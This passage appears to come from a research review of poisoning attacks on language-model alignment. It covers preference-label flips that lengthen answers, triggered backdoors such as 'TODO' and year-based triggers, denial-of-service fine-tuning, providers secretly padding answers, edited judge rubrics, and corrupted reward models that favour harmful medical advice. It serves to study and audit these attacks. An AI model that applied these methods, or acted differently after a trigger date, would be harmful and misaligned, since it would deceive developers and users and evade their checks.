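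### The version triggered by "How"

Wang and colleagues also built a version meant to lengthen only the answers to questions that begin with "How". In this version, the first step also requires the prompt to contain the trigger. Fewer than a quarter of the pairs contain it, so the researchers tightened the quality filter from 25% to 10% of the dataset. They seem to have kept the poisoning ratio at 5%, which would mean they flipped more than a fifth of the pairs with the trigger.

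| | Mean length, with "How" | Mean length, without | Harmful answers, with "How" | Harmful answers, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | 65.27 | 62.26 | 1.87% | 8.49% |
| Random flips | 67.08 | 61.29 | 9.70% | 19.60% |
| RankPoison | 80.82 | 71.09 | 2.61% | 14.26% |

The poisoning had a larger effect on prompts with the trigger word "How", but it also lengthened other answers. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean baseline on 70.15% of prompts with "How" and 54.37% of those without it. Answers to "How" questions grew by about 16 tokens on average, and the rest by about 9. Most prompts lack the trigger, so most of the added text went into answers the attacker had meant to leave alone.

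Safety also worsened mainly in these untriggered answers, where the share of harmful ones rose from 8.49% to 14.26%. This was a worse result than the triggerless attack produced across all prompts. A developer who tested this model without ever using the trigger word "How" could still have found longer and more harmful answers, even though a trigger is supposed to make an attack harder to notice.

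The reward model does not obviously account for the leak. On pairs without the trigger, it scored the longer answer higher 44.32% of the time, up only slightly from 43.55%. The leak may therefore arise mainly during reinforcement learning, when one language model learns from both kinds of prompt and a habit rewarded on "How" questions can spread to other prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

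A more recent attack has an effect much more confined to prompts containing the trigger. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) poisoned instruction-tuning data, which pairs prompts with example answers to imitate, rather than preference data. Each document came with a short summary for a terse request and a long one for a verbose request. They added a neutral phrase such as "Tell me seriously" to 2% of the terse requests and paired these with the long summary. For a set of legal cases, that was about 23 of 1,129 examples.

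They trained four Qwen3 and Gemma3 models of up to 12 billion parameters in this way. With the trigger, the models wrote summaries of legal cases 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as their usual terse ones, and summaries of news articles 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. Without the trigger, the summaries were hardly longer than a clean model's. Limiting the extra length to triggered requests was probably easier than it was for RankPoison because this attacker supplies the exact answer to imitate, whereas a label flip only changes which of two existing answers is preferred. It probably also helped that the models were already learning to write both short and long summaries, so the poison only had to change which requests got which length.

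The choice of trigger still mattered. When Li and colleagues used "Briefly" as the trigger instead of the usual "Tersely", the poisoned models also wrote long summaries for requests with similar words, such as "succinctly". Clean models also wrote somewhat longer summaries for these words, but poisoning increased the effect.

### Which way the original bias ran

The earlier calculation of how a few flips could strengthen a length bias started from data in which longer answers already won more often. In RankPoison's main experiment, by contrast, the clean reward model scored the longer answer higher in only 41.52% of test pairs, and in only 32.89% of those with "How" in the prompt. The attack raised the overall figure to 50.17%, so on this measure it removed a preference for shorter answers without creating one for longer answers. In the hh-rlhf run, the figure rose from 42.57% to 53.11%,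 which is a slight preference for longer answers.

The preference for shorter answers probably comes from the harmlessness labels rather than from something specific to PKU-SafeRLHF. Singhal and colleagues trained a harmlessness reward model on a different dataset, and it also favored shorter answers.

This makes the 36% increase harder to interpret. Clean training may have shortened the model's answers, in which case part of the increase came from the poison preventing that shortening. The length of the starting model's answers would show whether this happened, but Wang and colleagues compare the poisoned model only with the clean baseline.

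The share of pairs in which the longer answer scores higher is also only a rough guide to how long the language model's answers will be. The poisoned reward models had nearly the same share with the quality filter (50.17%) as without it (51.67%), yet answers averaged 86 tokens with the filter and 116 without it. The share doesn't reflect how much higher one answer scores than the other, and it is measured on answers from the dataset, not those that the language model writes during training.

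Flipping a label might have a larger or smaller effect on helpfulness data, where the preferred answer already tends to be the longer one. The attacker wouldn't need to undo a preference for brevity, but would have fewer pairs in which the rejected answer is longer. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They ran RankPoison with the same 25% filter and 5% poisoning ratio, but trained three newer models with DPO instead of RLHF. They used a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs and HH-RLHF with 160,800. The table gives the average increase in answer length over a clean model, with its standard error.

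| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 44% ± 1 | 55% ± 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 29% ± 2 | 108% ± 36 |
| Llama-2-13B | 25% ± 1 | 163% ± 55 |

The attack therefore works without a separate reward model. HH-RLHF covers helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and some evidence suggests that it favours longer answers overall. *Loose lips sink ships*, a 2023 paper on length bias, trained a reward model on this data, used it to score 4,000 generated answers, and found a strong correlation between length and score. The larger increases in length on HH-RLHF would fit the idea that poisoning works better when it reinforces an existing bias.

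However, the comparison is too loose to establish this. The two datasets differ in size and content as well as in any length bias, and the largest increases have wide margins of error. Kusaka and colleagues also calculated a percentage increase for each prompt and then averaged these percentages. An answer that grows from 10 tokens to 60 counts as a 500% increase, so a few very short clean answers can raise the average considerably. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with Wang's 36%, which was calculated from the two mean lengths.

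Evidence from formatting suggests that poisoning can work without an existing bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with UltraFeedback, where chosen answers average 198 words and rejected ones 175. They removed every pair that contained bold text or lists, then added a few pairs whose answers were identical except that the one marked as chosen used bold text or a list. They tested the resulting reward models by counting how often the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer scored higher.

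| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The reward model started with a mild preference for bold text and almost none for lists. Adding about 100 pairs, the smallest dose, raised its preference for lists by 20.5 points and for bold text by only 3.5. When Zhang and colleagues trained language models against reward models biased in this way, the language models used the favoured formats more often. Each injected pair isolates a single feature, which gives a much clearer signal than a flipped label, so the dose needed to increase length by flipping labels could be quite different.

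The experiments show that flipped labels can lengthen answers when the clean data favours shorter ones, but they don't show whether the same number of flips has a larger effect when the data already favours longer ones. A direct test would measure whether the clean reward model favours longer or shorter answers, then apply RankPoison to the helpfulness labels alone. No published study appears to have done this.

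### Small models, short answers and full access

Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to train anything larger than LLaMA-13B, and the later test by Kusaka and colleagues also used no model above that size. These models are small and old by current standards, and they showed no consistent trend with size. In the later test, the larger Llama model's answers grew slightly less than the smaller one's on PKU-SafeRLHF and apparently more on HH-RLHF.

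The answers in the main experiment were also very short. RankPoison added about 22 tokens on average, roughly one sentence, to replies that were often refusals. Current chat models commonly write answers of a thousand tokens or more, and the experiments don't show whether the same poison would lengthen such an answer by a third, by one sentence or not at all.

The attack also assumes access to the whole dataset, which Wang and colleagues call a worst case. A single annotator who labeled 2.5% of the data, as in the InstructGPT example, and flipped one pair in twenty, as RankPoison does, would alter only 0.125% of the dataset. Flipping every label in the batch would alter 2.5%, still below the 3% that worked.

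Several annotators acting together could come closer to reproducing the attack by choosing the much longer answer whenever two seem equally safe. Wang and colleagues suggest that future work restrict the attacker to a small part of the data, which would show how much of the effect remains. The only defence they tried, discarding the training pairs with the highest loss, weakened the attack but did not stop it.

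## What longer answers cost, and how this differs from denial of service

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, so every extra token requires another pass through the whole model. Prompt tokens take less time each because the hardware can process many of them at once. To avoid repeating work, the server stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache, which takes up memory until the answer ends. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that requests share this memory, so one person's long answer can slow down someone else's.

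The burden on memory grows faster than the answer does. With a prompt of $P$ tokens, the cache holds $P+t$ tokens when the model writes token $t$. Adding this up over an answer of $L$ tokens gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{L}(P+t) \approx PL + \tfrac{1}{2}L^2.$$

With a 500-token prompt, lengthening an answer from 1,000 to 1,360 tokens makes it 36% longer but raises this total by 60%.

Providers commonly charge several times more for output than for input. Li and colleagues, who built the trigger for overlong summaries, attribute the higher price to the time, energy and hardware that each output token takes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced these prices on 9 November 2026. The previous version cost $10 and $50.

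### A million answers a day

Suppose a poisoned model gives a million answers a day at $40 per million output tokens. RankPoison's main result was an increase in answer length of 22.5 tokens, or 36%. The table applies each figure separately to 1,000-token answers.

| Answers | Output cost per day, clean | Output cost per day, poisoned | Extra per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 tokens, as in the experiment | $2,524 | $3,425 | $329,000 |
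| 1,000 tokens, growing by 22.5 tokens | $40,000 | $40,901 | $329,000 |
| 1,000 tokens, growing by 36% | $40,000 | $54,400 | $5.3 million |

In the last case, the poison would more than cancel Anthropic's 20% price cut, since the clean answers would have cost $50,000 a day at the old price. The increase in the whole bill also depends on prompt length. It would be 33% with 500-token prompts and 12% with 10,000-token prompts.

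Padding can also cost money after the model has written it. Chat applications usually resend the conversation to the model with each new message, so the padding is billed again as input. At the full input price, five more messages would double the cost of the padding. At Anthropic's price for cached input, $0.20 per million tokens, doubling it would take 200 messages.

These are list prices, so they show what a customer would pay, not the provider's own costs. Under per-token billing, the customer pays for the padding and the provider's revenue rises. Under a flat subscription, the seller pays for the extra tokens, either by running more computation or, if it rents the model, through its own per-token bill. Subscribers may still lose out if their plan limits usage, because longer answers use up the allowance sooner.

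### What longer answers cost the reader

Longer answers also take more time to read. At 240 words a minute and three words to every four tokens, the 22.5 tokens that RankPoison added take about four seconds to read. An extra 360 tokens would take more than a minute. People also wait longer for the answer to finish, and some will pay to avoid waiting. Anthropic, for example, charges double for a mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times faster.

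Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) note further harms in *BenchOverflow*. Long answers can bury critical content, and they can crowd out later turns of a conversation because a model can take in only a limited amount of text. Both harms are plausible, but the study measured how many tokens models produced, not how people coped with long answers.

Evidence on whether longer answers reduce satisfaction is mixed. The slight preference for longer answers in WebGPT suggests that many readers don't mind length when they compare two answers side by side. However, those answers may have been more informative, and someone who judges a single pair doesn't have to read padded answers all day. None of the experiments on poisoned models covered here measured reading time, satisfaction or frustration in human users, so the claim that longer answers would annoy people enough to make them stop using a product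 remains untested.

### When length becomes denial of service

A denial-of-service attack makes a system unavailable to its users. Attackers traditionally flood the system with requests, but they can also make each request take far more computation. To separate such attacks from modest length inflation, it helps to check whether the answer ends normally and whether a user would notice. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, makes a similar distinction between "overthinking", where output stays on the task and stops normally but is needlessly long, and "unbounded drift", where output loses track of the task, fails to stop in time, or both.

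RankPoison's answers pass the first test, since the model finishes them after an extra sentence or so. A user probably wouldn't notice that sentence without seeing the clean model's answer. The overlong summaries produced by the other attack's trigger are easier to notice because the user had asked for terse ones. In one example, a legal summary that should have been one sentence came back as a paragraph. A language model used as a judge still rated the triggered summaries about as relevant and accurate as those written for a request to be verbose.

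Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, built an attack that fails both tests. They first asked seven models for extremely long outputs, such as "Hello" repeated thousands of times. The models refused or stopped early, averaging under 2,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that a model rarely writes more than the longest example in its fine-tuning data, so they spent less than a dollar to fine-tune GPT-4o through OpenAI's service on nine ordinary examples and one very long repetition.

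| GPT-4o's average answer, in tokens | Fine-tuned on ten clean examples | One of the ten poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Requests to repeat something | 489 | 16,384 |
| WizardLM (ordinary instructions) | 321 | 316 |
| MT-Bench (ordinary questions) | 214 | 205 |

The model could produce at most 16,384 tokens, so the output ended only because it hit that limit. The poisoned model ignored the number of repetitions requested, so anyone who asked for ten would notice at once. One such answer contains as many tokens as RankPoison adds across about 730 answers. Ordinary answers kept their length and quality ratings, so a developer who never tested a repetition request would have seen nothing wrong.

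This runaway behaviour depended on the poisoned text having a regular pattern. When the single poisoned example was a long article, the model's answers to the same instruction averaged only 1,433 tokens, and adding more poisoned examples didn't make them reach the limit. Teaching a model to write endless prose, which would look more like ordinary wordiness, seems harder than teaching it to repeat a word.

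Gu and colleagues note that whether extra length causes an outage also depends on the system around the model, including its spare capacity, its existing limits on output, and whether delayed requests pile up. If computing work rises in proportion to length, a 36% increase would take servers from being busy 60% of the time to 82%. Servers that were busy 80% of the time would need 109% of their capacity, so the queue would keep growing. In that case, a modest increase in length could make a service unavailable even though every answer ends normally.

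### Backdoors that lengthen the reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and many services hide these steps from users but charge for them as output. An attacker can lengthen these steps without changing the visible answer. In *BadReasoner*, Yi, Fei and colleagues (2025) made the added length depend on how many times the trigger word "TODO" appears in the prompt. They had a language model add one redundant check to the worked solutions for prompts with one "TODO", and two for prompts with two. They then fine-tuned reasoning models on a mixture of these examples and clean ones. The table compares QwQ-32B fine-tuned on such a mixture with a version fine-tuned only on clean data, using two sets of maths problems.

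| Problems and trigger | Tokens, clean → backdoored | Accuracy, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no trigger | 142 → 162 | 86% → 87% |
| GSM8K, "TODO" once | 142 → 313 | 88% → 87% |
| GSM8K, "TODO" twice | 145 → 424 | 88% → 88% |
| MATH-500, no trigger | 262 → 269 | 47% → 49% |
| MATH-500, "TODO" once | 272 → 759 | 49% → 78% |
| MATH-500, "TODO" twice | 273 → 891 | 50% → 78% |

On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the backdoor tripled the length of responses without improving the answers. On the harder MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose by 28 or 29 points. All five models tested improved there by at least 20 points when triggered, which suggests that the supposedly redundant checks were useful. The attack raised inference costs on both sets of problems, but it was clearly length inflation only on the easier ones.

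In *BadThink*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) aimed for a much larger effect. Their trigger was the sentence "Painstakingly reexamine your ratiocinations", and their poisoned examples placed a long, generic preamble before the real reasoning. They fine-tuned six models on 500 examples each, 30% of them poisoned. With the trigger, the reasoning became 7 to 18 times as long on MATH-500 and 30 to 64 times as long on GSM8K.

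Liu and colleagues say that the final answers stay correct, but their results support this only for the two largest models, which have 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their accuracy did not change on GSM8K and changed by at most 8 points on MATH-500. The smaller models' accuracy changed by up to 86 points. Most of these changes would be improvements if the paper's formula is read literally, but one of the clean models would then have solved at most 14% of GSM8K's easy problems, so the changes are more likely to be losses. Each test used only 15 problems, and the researchers removed outliers and degenerate outputs before scoring.

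Users still have to wait for reasoning they can't see. Liu and colleagues estimate that a typical triggered answer from the 32B model takes three to five minutes instead of five to ten seconds, and uses about 26 times the energy. Most users would notice such a wait, although they might blame a busy server. BadReasoner's twofold or threefold increase would be harder to notice.

P-DoS (the repetition attack), BadReasoner and BadThink all work through fine-tuning examples that the model imitates, and none uses preference pairs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a later round of RLHF could absorb their trigger from a contaminated public dataset, but did not test this. The nearest case in reinforcement learning is *Hail to the Thief* (2025), where several participants train a model together and share the answers it learns from. A malicious participant can use the shared answers to make the honest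 participants' models wordier. Raising the token limit from 1,024 to 1,536 did not make the answers much longer.

RankPoison appears to be the only published attack designed to lengthen answers through preference labels. In principle, someone who can inject preference pairs could mark an endless repetition as the chosen answer. It is an open question whether RLHF or DPO would then produce runaway output.

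### Who would gain from it

A rival company might want to make a competitor's model slower, more expensive or more tiresome to use. Liu and colleagues describe a rival that contributes to a fine-tuning dataset used by other companies, whose models then inherit the backdoor. A poison that needs no trigger would suit this purpose better than one with a rare trigger, because it would affect every customer. But the rival would profit only if customers switched to it rather than to a third company.

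A vandal has less reason to make answers slightly longer. An extra sentence in each answer causes no visible outage, whereas the repetition attack costs less than a dollar and any user can trigger it. Someone who wants to run up a particular company's bill could also request very long outputs, without any poisoning. Feiglin and colleagues connect this to "denial of wallet", which means exhausting a victim's money instead of its servers.

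A model's provider has the most direct motive, because it earns more from longer answers under per-token billing. It also doesn't need to poison any preference data. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways a provider could secretly lengthen answers, from a hidden instruction to fine-tuning with a hidden trigger. On four open models, each method made the average answer more than ten times as long, and average accuracy fell by only 1.9 percentage points. The test used multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer in a few words, so the increases might be smaller in ordinary chat.

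The hidden instruction was hard to detect from the answers alone. GPT-5.6, the judge, rated 97% of the resulting answers as natural, compared with 98.5% of the clean ones. Only 25% of the answers from the fine-tuned models were rated natural. No human users took part in this comparison.

Chen and colleagues also devised an audit that customers can run. It relies on their finding that if someone has already pushed a model to write at length, its answers grow much less when it is pushed again. The auditor sends a question, then separately sends the same question with a request for more detail, and compares the lengths of the answers. A question scores one point if the second answer is at most 60% longer than the first, and two if it is not longer. The audit flags a service if the three highest scores among 20 questions add up to at least 3. On the open models, the false alarm rate averaged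 below 2%.

The researchers then audited 15 services that sold access to GPT models, and flagged seven. They stress that this doesn't prove intent. Six of the seven also only just reached the threshold. All seven advertised GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.6-luna, while the four services offering the older GPT-4o-mini all scored zero. Newer models may add less when someone asks for more detail, and the false-alarm rate comes from tests on other models. But two services advertising GPT-5.6-luna scored 3 and 0, so the choice of model may not explain all of the difference.

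The audit also can't show who lengthened the answers. An outsider who poisoned the preference data might produce the same pattern, if the effect were large enough, and so might a provider that trained on biased preference data and never corrected the bias.

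## Lowering answer quality through preference data

Answers with the same total score can differ in specific qualities, such as honesty. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset graded by a language model, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. Truthfulness means that an answer's statements are correct, and honesty means that the answer makes clear where the model lacks information. One prompt asks for a summary of a hypothetical book called "Venetian Blinds". One answer gives an invented plot about two friends who travel to Venice, while another begins by stating that no such book exists. Both have a total score of 13, but the first has 1 for honesty and the second has 5. An attacker who marks the first as chosen rewards the less honest answer, and a developer who checks only total scores would see nothing wrong with the label.

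### Flips that barely change the total

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, built an attack from pairs like this and called it alignment deterioration. The attacker picks one dimension $d$ to damage. Write $r_d$ for an answer's score on that dimension and $r$ for its total score. The attack ranks all pairs by

$$\big[r_d(y_w) - r_d(y_l)\big] - \big|r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big|,$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer before any flip. The first term is large when the chosen answer is much better on the targeted dimension, and the second subtracts the gap in total score. The book pair gets 4 − 0 = 4. A pair whose chosen answer is two points better on all four dimensions gets 2 − 8 = −6, so the attacker leaves it alone.

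Fu and colleagues flipped the top 5% of pairs, 3,098 out of 61,966, and added the trigger "What do you think?" to the end of each flipped prompt. They then trained 22 open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, using DPO. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores each dimension separately, rated the answers. Attack success (AS) is the fall in the targeted score when the trigger is present, and the stealthiness score (SS) shows how little that score changes when it is absent:

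$$\text{AS} = r_d^{\text{clean}} - r_d^{\text{trigger}}, \qquad \text{SS} = 1 - \big|r_d^{\text{no-trigger}} - r_d^{\text{clean}}\big|.$$

Here $r_d^{\text{clean}}$ is the average score of the clean baseline, and the other two terms are the poisoned model's averages with and without the trigger. The table shows scores multiplied by 100. On this scale, most clean models scored between 50 and 65 for helpfulness.

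| Targeted dimension | Smallest fall | Average fall, 22 models | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 21.2 | 42.8 | 57.7 |
| Instruction-following | 15.3 | 36.9 | 47.5 |
| Truthfulness | 1.9 | 11.9 | 20.1 |
| Honesty | 0.2 | 5.3 | 11.6 |

With the trigger, many models lost most of their helpfulness score. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell the most, from 64 to 6. Without the trigger, the targeted score moved by no more than about two points in almost every test. The largest change was 3.2 points, in the attack on Yi-1.5-6B's honesty, which failed because the trigger lowered the score by only 0.2.

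The stealthiness score covers only the targeted dimension, so it would not reveal damage to the other three. The attack was also less stealthy on another dataset. When Fu and colleagues used it to lower the helpfulness of Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, the score fell by 37 points with the trigger and changed by 12 without it. (Four alternatives to DPO did not stop the attack either.)

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, helpfulness fell by 36 points in the smallest model and 56 in the largest, partly because larger models started with higher scores. The clean 0.5B model scored 46 and the clean 14B model 65, while the poisoned versions scored 10 and 12 with the trigger, a loss of about four-fifths in both cases.

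### Triggers that depend on the year

In another experiment, every training prompt stated the current year. Fu and colleagues put 2022 or 2023 in the clean prompts and 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned ones, which made up 3% of the data. They then tested the models on years that never appeared in training.

| Model and score | 2020–2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, helpfulness | 63 | 27 | 27 | 28 | 32 |
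| Qwen1.5-14B, helpfulness | 63 | 19 | 18 | 19 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B, truthfulness | 71 | 62 | 58 | 53 | 52 |
| Qwen1.5-14B, truthfulness | 71 | 67 | 67 | 68 | 68 |

The poison carried over to later years, and Llama's truthfulness fell further with 2026 and 2027 in the prompt than with the years used for training. A developer who tested such a model with 2023 in the prompt would see normal answers, but every user would get worse ones once the date changed. Poison tied to versions 1.1 and 1.2 similarly lowered helpfulness at version 1.4, though Llama lost only about 7 points there.

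The year experiment also helps rule out another explanation for the main result, that adding "What do you think?" changes the question and so could lower the quality of an answer even without poison. All the prompts in this experiment had the same form and differed only in the number, yet helpfulness still fell by more than 30 points.

Fu and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in testing and differently after release. The results show that a model can learn a rule based on a date and apply it to new dates, but not that the model recognised a test or had any reason to hide its behaviour.

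Wording similar to the trigger can also set off part of the effect. The phrase "What are your thoughts?", used in place of the original trigger, lowered helpfulness by 19 points in Llama-3-8B and 29 in Qwen1.5-14B, while "How do you see it?" lowered it by only 2 and 6. Ordinary users could therefore set off a weaker version of the attack by accident.

### Why helpfulness falls further than honesty

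Fu and colleagues observe that truthfulness and honesty are more resilient, but they don't test why. The flipped pairs may partly explain it. In the table, each arrow points from the answer that became rejected to the one that became chosen.

| Targeted dimension | Score on that dimension | Total score | Length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.34 → 2.43 | 14.35 → 14.15 | 230 → 163 |
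| Instruction-following | 4.53 → 2.09 | 13.49 → 13.11 | 173 → 178 |
| Truthfulness | 4.88 → 2.59 | 13.32 → 13.14 | 155 → 205 |
| Honesty | 4.41 → 2.10 | 13.26 → 12.90 | 163 → 174 |

The size of the gap cannot be the reason, since the helpfulness pairs have the smallest gap and produced the largest fall. Length may be part of the reason. The newly chosen answers in the helpfulness pairs are 29% shorter, so the model could satisfy these labels just by writing less when the trigger appears. But length can't be the whole reason, because instruction-following also fell a long way and its pairs hardly differ in length.

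Another possible reason is the requirement that total scores stay close, so an answer that loses about two points on one dimension has to gain nearly as much on the others. In a truthfulness example, the prompt asks for a deliberately implausible answer to "How often was he born?" The flip makes "a thousand times a day" the chosen answer and "once" the rejected one. The chosen answer is false, but it does what the user asked, as does the answer that invents a plot for "Venetian Blinds". A model trained on such pairs may learn to go along with odd requests rather than to make false statements in general. If these examples are typical, the requirement that hides the flips also weakens the attack on truthfulness and honesty.

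A model can also become unhelpful just by leaving things out, whereas a false answer needs content that conflicts with what the model learned earlier. Consistent with this, an ordinary user had difficulty planting false claims through votes, and the model still answered open questions correctly. But when the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* could write the training examples directly, the model repeated the planted falsehood in 93% of open-ended answers. An attacker who can inject text, rather than only flip labels, can therefore easily damage a model's truthfulness on a narrow topic.

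The scoring may also exaggerate the difference. ArmoRM can detect that an answer is short or incomplete, but it cannot look up whether a confident claim is true.

### Changing a judge's grading criteria

When an LLM judge labels the pairs, an attacker can lower quality by editing the judge's rubric, a written list of criteria, without changing any individual record. Developers usually check a rubric by measuring how often the judge agrees with human choices on a benchmark. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that someone can edit a rubric so that the judge still passes this check but makes worse choices on other data. They call this rubric-induced preference drift.

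The attacker sees small samples from the benchmark and the target data, and can change only the wording of the rubric. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrites the rubric to correct a list of the judge's supposed mistakes. The benchmark cases on the list are real mistakes, but the target cases are ones the judge got right and the attacker relabeled as mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 has no information about this relabeling, so it produces a rubric that works on the benchmark and fails on the target. The attacker repeats the process with many candidate rubrics and keeps the one that does worst on the target while doing at least as well as the original on held-out benchmark cases.

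The table shows how often the judge, Qwen3-14B, agreed with the human choices before and after the edit.

| Benchmark and target data | Agreement on benchmark | Agreement on target |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback, "Real" prompts | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| Helpfulness: UltraFeedback, "Creative" prompts | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
| Harmlessness: PKU-SafeRLHF, RMB | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
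| Harmlessness: HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

In blind comparisons, language models and people tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. Some of the drift occurs without an attack. On the "Real" prompts, random rewording lowered agreement to 57.2%, which accounts for about half of the full effect. On RMB, random rewording caused a drop of only 2.4 points, so nearly all of the 27.9-point fall came from the directed search.

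Ding and colleagues then used the judge's labels to train Llama-3-8B with DPO. DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers of models trained on labels from the edited rubric with those of models trained on labels from the original. A win rate of 50% would mean the edit had made no difference.

| Training data | Test data | Win rate, helpfulness | Win rate, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Benchmark | 43.1% | 33.7% |
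| Target | Target | 40.2% | 41.7% |
| Both | Benchmark | 39.7% | 23.9% |
| Both | Target | 43.0% | 34.1% |

The first row is the most surprising because the judge's benchmark accuracy hadn't fallen. Ding and colleagues explain that the benchmark measures accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons, while the trained model depends on the whole pattern of the judge's preferences. Two judges can make the same number of mistakes, but if one judge's mistakes are mostly biased in the same direction, a model can learn that bias as a rule.

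In the helpfulness example, the edited rubric favoured brevity, and the trained model gave one-token answers even when a short explanation would have been more useful. In the harmlessness example, the rubric treated not engaging as the safest choice, and the model refused harmless requests. Neither example involved a trigger. However, the attack changed far more labels than RankPoison did. Agreement fell from 61.9% to 52.4%, so the judge changed at least 9.5% of its choices on the target data.

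### A reward model that learns to prefer bad advice

An attacker could also corrupt a reward model after its main training and then share it for download. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested how far the damage from a narrow set of bad preferences would spread. They further trained two of the Skywork reward models discussed earlier, each on 1,000 pairs from a single field, either medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as chosen.

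The harmful answers sounded reasonable. In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure during a fever. The chosen answer says there is usually no need to hurry to an emergency department, and the rejected one says a medical professional should see the child that day. As a control, Puri and Prakash trained another copy of the model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as chosen.

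The models were tested on 799 new pairs from eight fields, written by a different language model. The results below are for Skywork-Llama-8B. The margin is the sound answer's average score minus the harmful one's, and the last column gives the overall score on RewardBench 2.

| Extra training | Harmful answer preferred | Average margin | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 37.1 | 83.8 |
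| Politeness control | 9.5% | 3.0 | Not given |
| Medical, harmful | 87.6% | −2.6 | 78.5 |
| Financial, harmful | 97.6% | −3.6 | 79.0 |

The bad preference spread beyond the field used in training. The model trained on medical advice preferred the harmful answer in 97% of legal pairs and 95% of sports pairs. Yet both corrupted versions beat the unmodified Skywork-Qwen-8B on RewardBench 2, so a developer choosing by that score could have picked a corrupted one.

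The spread was limited. On broader questions, such as what someone would do as ruler of the world, the corrupted models preferred the harmful answer in only 17% and 37% of pairs. They also remained mostly correct on RewardBench 2's safety questions. They seem to have learned a preference for plausible bad advice, but not for harmful answers in general.

Two changes inside the model produced this result. A reward model calculates its score from its internal representation of the last token. Training on any narrow preference, including politeness, made the representations of sound and harmful answers much more alike, which shrank the margin between their scores from 37 to about 3. Most of this shrinkage had happened by step 10 of 63, but the medical model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8% of pairs. After that, a small further shift from the harmful labels was enough to put the harmful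 answers ahead. RewardBench 2 checks only which answer scores highest, so it doesn't detect a smaller margin if the order stays the same.

Of these tests, the politeness control most closely resembles a mild loss of quality. Its chosen answers were warmer but tended to be less specific. For afternoon headaches, the chosen answer suggested water and breaks, while the rejected one also named caffeine withdrawal and eye strain as possible causes. After this training, the reward model preferred harmful advice in 9.5% of all pairs and 22% of medical ones. Puri and Prakash suggest it may have done so because the harmful answers were also more reassuring. Poisoned data that favors pleasant, vague answers might therefore also make a reward model worse at detecting bad advice.

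Puri and Prakash acknowledge that nobody has shown that these reward models would corrupt a language model trained against them. They did train the underlying language models directly on the same pairs with DPO. Llama-3.1-8B then favoured the harmful answer in 67% to 71% of the test pairs, up from 25%, but none of the 800 answers that the DPO-trained models wrote to broad questions was misaligned. Because the extra training set contained only the 1,000 harmful pairs, the experiment shows what someone can do to a finished reward model, but not what 1,000 bad pairs would do if mixed into a large clean dataset.

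### Quality loss without a trigger

The largest falls in helpfulness so far depend on a trigger. It is harder to lower helpfulness on all prompts by flipping labels, because a small share of wrong labels weakens the preference for the better answer without reversing it. If every clean label favours the better answer, an attacker without a trigger would have to flip more than half of the labels to reverse the preference. But if all the flipped prompts contain a trigger that no clean prompt has, every label on prompts with the trigger favours the worse answer, and the model can learn that preference without contradicting any clean label.

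In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues flipped harmlessness labels and trained 7-billion-parameter models with DPO. With a trigger, flipping about 0.5% of the labels made answers noticeably more harmful if the attacker chose the most influential pairs. Without a trigger, the attacker had to flip the most influential 25% of the labels to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Even random flips with a trigger worked much better than carefully chosen flips without one.

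Random flips also lower general quality slowly. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026), GPT-5 compared answers from DPO-trained models with those of the starting models. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the trained models' win rates by 5 to 9 percentage points, and flipping 40% lowered them by 16 to 19. The trained models still won more than half of the comparisons. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) likewise found that training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong.

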